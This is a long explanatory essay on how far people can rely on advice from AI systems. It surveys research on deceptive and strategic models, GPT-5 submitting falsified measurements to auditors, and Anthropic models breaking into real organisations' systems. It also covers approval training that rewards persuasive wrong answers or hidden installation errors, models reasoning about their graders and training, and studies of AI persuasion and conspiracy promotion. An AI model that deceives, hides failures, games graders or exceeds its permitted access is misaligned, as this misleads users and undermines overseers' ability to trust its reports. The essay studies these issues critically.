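In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI were neglecting a simple option, an AI that gives advice and leaves people to act on it. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he could. It displays the best route and leaves the driver to take it or not, whereas an agent would calculate the same route and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very general AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate which action scored highest on some measure, then explain the calculation in a user-friendly way, with the likely consequences and the main alternatives.

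If he was right, the mediator's job is much easier. Google Maps gains nothing when a driver takes the motorway, so if it sends someone down a closed road, the cause is missing information. A driver who knows the area will probably notice.

Yudkowsky replied a month later that the map is a misleadingly easy case. Drivers and programmers both know what makes a route good, mostly that it is quick, but nobody can write down what makes a hospital plan good in the same way. The system would also have to pick a few plans out of an enormous number and describe them to someone who can't foresee all their consequences. Whether a description is user-friendly depends on how the user reacts to it, so the system needs some model of the user. A system that searches for the description that gets the best reaction is already choosing its words for their effect on the reader, even if the reaction its makers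 wanted was understanding. This objection seems strong when the answer is two pages of prose, but much weaker when it is a single number.

The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that tools would tend to become agents anyway. People are slow, so a company that lets its system act will get more done than a rival that waits for approval. A system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run should also learn faster than one that can't. Coding agents have since developed much as he predicted. When such an agent does stop to ask for approval, the mediator decides whether it can finish its task, while the driver's decision never affects the map's task that much.

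Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, returned to the idea with a more detailed design called Scientist AI. They think the danger comes from agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Like Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, they expect almost any goal to lead a capable agent to seek power, and they add that nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes. Their system would only try to understand. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to estimate how probable an answer is.

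The hospital manager could ask such a system how likely it is that patients will need more than ten of the ward's beds on a January weekend. Given the data, one probability is the best answer, whether or not she then signs the rota. Training would push the system towards that probability, even if people disliked it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the system to become more accurate with more computing power, but they cite evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

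Even a system that only makes forecasts can influence what it forecasts. If it predicts that the ward will close, nurses may look for other jobs, and the ward may then have to close. Training that rewards accuracy alone could favour predictions that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system should predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or can't affect anything. The manager's forecast would then be slightly wrong, because people in her world do read forecasts, but the system would gain nothing by influencing them.

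In principle, this design removes both the aims and the pressure to please. But it is a research plan, and part of Yudkowsky's objection still applies. The system would explain its answers in summaries, which always leave something out. The manager could ask for the justification behind each step, as the design allows, or rely on the probability alone.

### Signs of aims in current models

Today's assistants learned first from text written by people with all sorts of aims, and then from training that rewarded them for satisfying users and completing tasks. The evidence so far is mixed on whether this has given them aims of their own.

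Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. It considered that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and this influenced what it did. The two researchers, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests. They had not tried to elicit it, and the test environments didn't mention training.

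An answerer needs a goal beyond the current answer to earn trust over 200 answers and then exploit it once. GLM-5.3's reasoning sometimes went beyond the answer it was writing. As far as Højmark and Newman could tell, the model thought the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, but they point out that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. An answer written to protect the model's goals is strategic, but it is meant to influence training. Someone who only reads the answer may be no worse off, or even better off if the model is protecting its honesty.

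An answerer can also get an aim from its instructions. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* covers GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken. In some tests, GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, though it showed deceptive tendencies less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. Goals in the system prompt, including strong statements that the model had only one goal, significantly influenced this behaviour. So a mediator can face a strategic answerer even if the model has no aims until somebody supplies one. The hospital manager can't see the prompt that the supplier wrote for her purchasing assistant.

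In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to retrieve secret text from a target computer. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In the September assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had since rerun the models from various points in the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said that its surroundings were simulated. Clearer signs that they were real made the model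 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task, but no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts at concealment. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. The scan looked for signs of internet access, so it doesn't measure how often the same bias affects ordinary answers.

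Nobody was approving each step in these incidents, so they aren't direct evidence about misleading a mediator, but they suggest a kind of error she should expect. Suppose the developer's coding agent needs disk space, and he asks it whether a folder contains only spare copies. An agent with this bias may say yes because that lets the work continue. It isn't choosing the answer for its effect on him, but the error still occurs where his approval matters most. He might do better to show the folder to a fresh copy of the model that has no task to finish, since separate copies judged the evidence better than the one in the middle of its task.

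One of Anthropic's observations comes closer to showing a strategic answer. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its replies. That is a reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence because the model's replies were inconsistent and other cues swayed them too. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

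### What a chimpanzee can teach about scheming

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) question whether tests like these reveal aims. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and excited researchers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

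Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on scheming makes similar mistakes. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't define scheming clearly, and describes results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and intentions. In one well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring service and did the browsing for the model.

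Summerfield and colleagues' point about control conditions is easiest to see in a study of sandbagging, which found that a model did worse on dangerous questions when told to answer wrongly than when told to answer correctly. We would see the same result if models simply tend to follow instructions. Other studies give the model two conflicting goals in a menacing story, such as solving as many problems as possible and shutting itself down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict in a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better, and nobody would consider that a threat.

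They also compare a language model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly, even in an improvised scene, may be gentle at home. Similarly, when a model blackmails someone in a contrived story, we learn that it can produce blackmail, but little about how often it would do so elsewhere.

Summerfield and colleagues give three reasons to expect that scheming could arise in future models, and they don't claim that it is unlikely. Training with badly specified rewards produces unwanted behaviour, the training text is full of examples of people scheming, and agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

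The criticisms from Summerfield and colleagues apply unevenly to the later evidence. GLM-5.3's reasoning appeared in tests that nobody had designed to produce it, so the complaint about contrived stories doesn't apply. But the transcripts are still selected examples, and reading them as what the model "wants" assumes a lot. Anthropic's experiments with altered evidence are the sort of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and Anthropic heeded their warning in its September correction. But the models had been ordered to attack a computer and were pursuing that task, so the incidents don't show that they had aims of their own.

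The explanation that models merely follow instructions is less comforting to a mediator than to a researcher, because the mediator's supplier may have written the instructions.

There is fairly good evidence that a model can pursue a goal at the expense of accuracy, but much weaker evidence that current models have lasting aims that a reader's decision would serve. Most of the weaker evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

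### How rewarding approval can reward looking right

Approval training can fit answers to readers' weaknesses without any of this. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and how the reward model scores it. The reward model replaces the raters because asking people about every answer would cost too much, and training uses only its score.

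Suppose raters are judging answers about hospital staffing, and they approve each sort of answer at these rates.

| Sort of answer | Share that raters approve |
|---|---|
| Right, and what the rater expected | 90% |
| Wrong but polished | 60% |
| Right, but unwelcome | 50% |
| "I don't know" | 30% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 20% |

Suppose also that the model can work out the right answers to half of the questions, and that these are all of the expected sort. On that half, right answers win approval 90% of the time, more often than any other answer, so training encourages the model to be right. On the other half, it can't be right. At first its wrong answers are clumsy and win approval 20% of the time. The model then tries variations, and training strengthens the ones that win approval more often. Polished wrong answers win approval 60% of the time, twice as often as admitting ignorance, so the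 model learns to write them.

The share of correct answers stays at 50%, but approval rises from 55% to 75%, so anyone who goes by the ratings will think the model has improved. The raters' miss rate has tripled, from 20% to 60%. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to get anything from the raters.

The table also has a case in which training makes the model less accurate than it could have been. An unwelcome right answer earns 50% and the polished wrong answer earns 60%, so training favours the wrong answer even when the model could have worked out the right one.

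A model can learn to flatter because raters often prefer agreement to accuracy. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to be helpful became more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear.

Flattery also varies more from reader to reader than other errors shaped by approval. The manager can guard against averages over the wrong months by asking about dates, but a model that has learned to agree will agree with whatever she believes, which she usually reveals in her question. If she writes that she is thinking of closing the ward, she is more likely to receive a case for closing it. She can partly avoid this by asking what the hospital should do with the ward at weekends without giving her own view.

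### An experiment with human reviewers

The arithmetic shows that approval training could reward answers for looking right, but not that it does. Wen and colleagues tried to measure whether it does, using 150 hours of work by human reviewers and two small open-weight models that are now well behind the best models.

In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth in that time. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run tests. The 35 reading reviewers were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the ten programming reviewers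 were students with experience with the programming language.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a score based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a score based on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, reviewers usually wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

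They then compared how often reviewers accepted wrong answers from the models before and after training, on questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

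The miss rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first case and 18.3 in programming. Reviewers' overall approval rate also rose, by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The worked example shows the same pattern. If the hospital manager's miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, with 10% of answers wrong and 95% of right ones accepted, the share of her accepted answers that were wrong would rise from 4.6% to 7.1%.

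The reviewers tried at least as hard on the trained models' answers. On programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on their tests, which the wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the training score had made the models more misleading.

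They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance here. This would be expected if there was no deliberate deception, but the detector may simply not work on other models.

### The critique and the reply

While trying to build on this work, Chandna and colleagues found that the trained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They found in the code that the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of an average one. Another language model, asked whether these fragments contained enough to settle the question, judged that they did not in 88.6% of the training cases and 86.4% of the validation cases. The reward model, which scored the answers, didn't see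 the passage at all.

Under these conditions the reading model could rarely find the right answer, and its training score didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original result for the model trained on chatbot preferences, though without human reviewers. Then they gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could take in text of that length, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% instead of staying near chance (50%), and they no longer saw the score rise while accuracy fell.

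They also ran a version that kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy fell back towards guessing, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. So cutting the passages explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original pattern also depended on the older model or the original instructions. Because the effect went away after fairly small changes, it is a poor guide to how other models will behave.

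The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups, and no people judged the answers. About 30% of the corrected model's answers were still wrong, and nobody measured whether those had become more persuasive. That measurement would matter most to a mediator, because her miss rate depends only on the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also found that the programming model received a truncated problem about a third of the time. They didn't repeat that training, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults accounted for most of the effect in the programming set-up.

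Wen and colleagues replied that they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They said they neither instructed the answering models to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception as such, and that many companies also cut long inputs because they lack the computing power to train on them. They still think their work illustrates unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as "unintended". Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the missing text, and think a company would treat it as a bug.

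The reply seems stronger on the reward model than on the answerer. Raters who don't read everything are common, and a reward model that learns from them will have similar gaps. Hiding most of the passage from the answerer is harder to defend as realistic, though it does resemble the ordinary situation of a model facing questions that are too hard for it. In the worked example, the damage occurs on the half of the questions that the model can't answer. The experiments provide evidence about what happens on such questions, but little about what share of questions a capable model with full information couldn't answer.

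### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses approval training when raters observe only part of what a system does, so bugs in an experiment don't affect its argument. Raters commonly have this partial view when assistants search the web or run programs in the background.

In their model, a careful rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whatever she thinks is better. Ordinary approval training treats her preferences as judgements of what really happened, as if she had seen everything. So it trains the system to produce evidence that looks good to her, which may not be the same as producing good results.

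She may then overestimate the system more than she would overestimate the best possible one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Or the system may give up something of real value so that she underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. They prove that at least one of these must happen if training produces behaviour that isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour isn't one that looks best to her. The proof assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, and that the same events always produce the same evidence.

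For example, suppose the best behaviour is worth 10 points but the rater would value it at 8. Training instead finds behaviour that is worth 7 and that she values at 9. A rating can rise relative to the true value only if the rater underestimates less or overestimates more, and here both happen. She goes from underestimating by 2 points to overestimating by 2. Although she no longer underestimates, the system has lost 3 points of real value.

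Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error out of the log. A user who isn't suspicious enough of a silent log will prefer it to one that shows an error, so training teaches the assistant to hide failures. A user who is too suspicious may take silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, and the assistant then learns to prove it did the work by printing long reports that she would rather not read.

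So being more suspicious doesn't by itself solve the problem. If a manager marks down every memo that lacks a page of supporting figures, staff will include the figures, even when their time would have been better spent on the advice.

Lang and colleagues show that the gap disappears if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it, like the judge who knows how the prosecutor runs his investigations. Real raters don't have this knowledge. Training can also account for what raters can and can't see. In three of four toy experiments this led to the truly best behaviour, which ordinary training never reached, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. In some cases this correction is impossible, because two different sets of human preferences would produce exactly the same ratings.

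Their theorem doesn't predict how large the errors will be, and it holds even if the system intends nothing. Both sides in the dispute over the reading experiments accept that there is an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues add that it has already affected commercial models trained on the reactions of their own users, which they consider importantly different from the judgements of paid raters. The two sides still disagree about how much effect the incentive has in ordinary training, where the model usually has the information it needs and being right is often the easiest way to win approval.

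### Reasoning about the grader

Approval training may also affect a model's aims. A model can keep whatever style raters happened to reward without thinking about the raters. But a model that can reason might do better by working out what the grader wants in each case, and training would then reward that reasoning too. OpenAI calls this sort of reasoning metagaming. Near the end of training aimed at capabilities, its researchers saw, in some scenarios, examples so elaborate that they found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

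A model can guess wrongly about how it will be graded. OpenAI gives the example of a test of whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The model may correctly recognise that its alignment is being tested, yet conclude that it will score well by following every instruction. It then fails the test even though it chose its answer to suit the grader.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training grew out of habits of this kind. If they are right, a model could move from writing what raters liked to reasoning about what will score well, and then to reasoning about what the score will do to it, becoming more strategic with each step without any developer intending this. The evidence for the whole sequence is their guess from reading transcripts, and the model may have learned such reasoning in another way.

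They recommend studying these tendencies throughout training, since a test of the finished model may miss how the tendencies arose. They also urge developers who find such reasoning to disclose it publicly. A mediator depends on that disclosure because she sees the answers but not the training.

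## How far AI can move a person who is free to refuse

A bad answer does harm only if the mediator accepts it, whatever training has done to the answerer. Researchers don't have to wait for a model to develop aims of its own to measure how often people accept such answers. They can tell a model what to argue for, let it talk to someone, and see whether that person changes her mind. Unlike the AI-box games, these experiments have many participants, and most have a comparison group.

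### A quiz with an adviser who may be lying

A paid quiz is the closest match to a mediator's work. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone. Others discussed each question by text with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or another participant who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

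The table gives the share of questions that quiz takers got right.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (working alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When it argued for the wrong answer, it lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, nearly twice as much as they did.

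Even so, people rejected most of Claude's wrong answers. They chose the answer Claude argued for 45.7% of the time when it was wrong and 88.6% of the time when it was right. Claude isn't responsible for all of that 45.7%, because people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. It misled them on roughly one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

With these rates in the filter formula, if 10% of an adviser's answers were wrong and it argued equally hard for all of them, 5.4% of the answers people accepted would be wrong. Their check would cut the error rate by almost half, even though the adviser was arguing for its wrong answers. People would do better with this adviser than alone as long as it argued for the right answer more than 55% of the time. But an adviser that met this threshold could still leave them worse off if it lied only on the questions where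 mistakes do the most harm.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also wore off, starting at about 13 points and shrinking by about a point with each question. It shrank because people followed Claude's wrong answers less and less often, while they followed its right answers about as often as before. They were getting better at telling the two apart, not just becoming more suspicious.

People seem to have become more careful after noticing that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and the rate at which they went along with it then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Greater knowledge among these people doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the rate hardly changed among those who caught a human persuader (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

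A person can catch an adviser this way only if they know some of the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested students on questions so hard that a similar group got 47% right, when guessing would give 50%. Students who learned the true answer after each conversation ended up following a consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time. Without that feedback, students couldn't see the assistant's record, and the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

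The hospital manager could catch a lie about last month's bed numbers, but an answerer that lied only about how quickly the ward can reopen would give her no reason to become careful. Claude couldn't choose its lies this way in the quiz, because it was randomly assigned answers to defend. The 45.7% miss rate is therefore for lies that weren't tailored to the reader, and it probably understates how often a strategic answerer with the same skill could deceive people.

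### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The quiz takers often half knew the answer. By contrast, in the four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

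The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily, with similar results. On average, the truth was no more persuasive than the theories, but it produced large changes more often. Belief fell by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, and rose that much for 7% of those who heard the case for it.

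People's impressions of the conversation were a poor guide. In both of these experiments, participants who heard arguments for the conspiracy theory rated them as stronger than other participants rated the arguments against it. One reason may be that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model that supported the theory was agreeing with them.

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points when told to promote a theory and lowered it by 11.0 when told to argue against one. The increase was smaller than before partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. But when it did argue for the theory, belief rose even in the conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, and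 the manager's summer average is an example of it.

Among the newer models in the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as instructed and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2's behavior is reassuring for a hospital that worries about its supplier's system prompt. It is much less reassuring if the model has a misleading aim of its own, because the protection comes from the model's refusal to mislead and not from the reader.

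After each misleading conversation in the first experiment, a second AI told the participant about the deception and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The same thing happened with the standard model. So these beliefs were easy to correct, but the AI correcting them had the earlier conversation and the information that it was misleading. A manager who has signed a bad rota may not hear from anyone who knows what was wrong with the memo until after the ward has closed.

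People were also less willing to act on a false belief than to adopt it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and stated how likely they would be to share it. Claude's arguments for a theory raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only 8.8 percentage points, an increase that may have been due to chance. Arguments against a theory reduced that share by 23.9 points on average across the models. The posts were never published, so these results only measure intentions, but they suggest that people hold what they say in public to a higher standard than what they privately believe. The same may be true of a manager who has to put her name to a decision.

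### Against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled persuaders with strong reasons to try. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. They did not know which they had been talking to. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

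The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations.

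| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive in every comparison until Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the length and speed of the human debaters' replies. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across humans and AI systems, the number of checkable claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

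Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from quantity. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage over humans was partly linked to its use of words like "absolutely" and "completely", but in these experiments the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost nothing to do with whether the persuader's claims were accurate. This is worrying for a mediator who relies on sensing that something is off, but the participants had little time to check anything, since the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

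The manager could ask for fifty words instead of two pages, but shorter answers only brought the AI down to the level of a coached debater, who still moved opinions by almost ten points. Or she could read the long version slowly and check some of it. If an answer contained 37 claims and ten were false, which is close to the proportion in the first conspiracy experiment, she would find at least one false claim 81% of the time by checking five at random.

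The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could change what people did. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The canvassers came from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The changes in opinion mostly faded. Between five and ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered a second survey had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months afterwards. This fading would be of little benefit to a manager who decided the same afternoon. Waiting overnight might not help much either, since some earlier studies found that changes in opinion after talking to a chatbot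 lasted for weeks.

### Why so little of this appears outside experiments

People seem much harder to persuade outside survey experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

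Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in politics and found very few. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message and reported that only 1.7% replied. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience. Election results have many causes, so they are a crude way to look for AI persuasion, but the low reply rate offers a simple explanation of why a persuasive chatbot might change few votes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers it easier to be persuasive than to get someone's attention or change a view she already holds.

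These are good reasons to worry less about elections, but they don't help the mediator much. She asked the question, so the answerer already has her attention, and she often asks because she has no firm view. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas the mediator's whole conversation is about the manager's ward. Her situation combines the covert chatbot's hidden aim with the open conversation's focus, and no group in the experiment had both.

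In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked with Sperber on epistemic vigilance, argues more generally that people are not gullible. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the arguments and ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. They more often err by rejecting something true than by accepting something false. He concludes that propaganda and advertising change fewer minds than we tend to assume, and work best on people who were already inclined to agree.

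The quiz fits Mercier's view fairly well. People followed right answers nearly twice as often as wrong ones, and trusted the AI less after they caught it. The conspiracy experiments fit it less well, since false arguments worked about as well as true ones. But Costello and colleagues chose theories on which people were undecided, so participants had fewer existing beliefs to check the arguments against. The debating experiments are the hardest to reconcile with Mercier's view. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, although most of the effect later faded.

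If people protect themselves from being misled mainly by comparing claims with what they already know, the manager should be best protected in her own field and least protected where she most needs advice. Mercier could therefore be right about people in general even if she is easy to mislead about reopening wards.

### When the mediator expects deception

Most participants in these experiments had no particular reason to distrust their partner. A mediator who has read about strategic answers would.

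Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much it helps to know a chatbot's aim. They had 1,500 British adults discuss policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. People who received no warning moved 12.6 points towards its position. A label identifying it as an AI made no difference, and nearly everyone already knew it was one. But people who also saw its instructions moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more and wrote slightly more messages, so the smaller effect wasn't due to their leaving early.

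The economists' models of self-interested senders predict this reduction, but a mediator seldom sees the sender's instructions. She is more like the quiz takers, who knew only that their partner might be unhelpful, and whose accuracy still fell 15 points when Claude argued for the wrong answer.

General warnings have had mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Belief still fell by 9.1 points. The AI was usually arguing for the truth, so a warning that worked might not have been a good thing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about briefly teaching people about AI.

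A warning can also make the manager more resistant without making her more accurate, if it leads her to reject right and wrong answers alike. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, but not whether people ended up closer to the truth. Better evidence that people can learn to tell good advice from bad comes from the quiz, where compliance fell only for wrong answers, and from the experiments in which people received feedback.

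Arguing back may help too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked with a language model about a question such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people thought of an AI's opinion as fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another study in which it didn't matter whether people thought their partner was human. But a mediator loses nothing by raising objections with a machine as she would with a colleague.

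### What none of these experiments tried

None of these studies gave people days to decide, let them consult colleagues, or used professionals whose job was to check advice in their own field. Liu and colleagues barred quiz takers from searching the web or using AI tools, and the study of consistently wrong assistants also told students not to use outside sources. Those rules kept other influences out of the experiments, but the manager checks an answer mostly by looking things up.

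If an answerer knows that the manager will check every claim, it has to mislead her with true ones. GPT-4o was similarly limited when its instructions allowed only accurate arguments. In the conversations where it did argue for the conspiracy theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. This rough comparison suggests that checking every claim would remove about a third of an answerer's power to mislead. To remove more, the manager would have to ask what the answer left out.

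Extra time should help if the AI's advantage comes from producing claims faster than people can consider them. Training probably helps too, though the evidence is indirect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that students who enjoyed thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. Colleagues should help most when they know things the mediator doesn't, such as what happened on the ward in January.

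Participants also had little at stake. Losing a quiz bonus or a few pence for charity is a weaker reason to be careful than the manager has. On the other hand, the AI systems had nothing at stake and argued for whatever conclusion someone had assigned to them.

In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a chess experiment that would include several of the missing conditions. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and takes advice from three experts. One wants her to win, and the other two are trying to make her lose. She knows that two are lying, but not which. The test is whether she plays better with their advice than without it.

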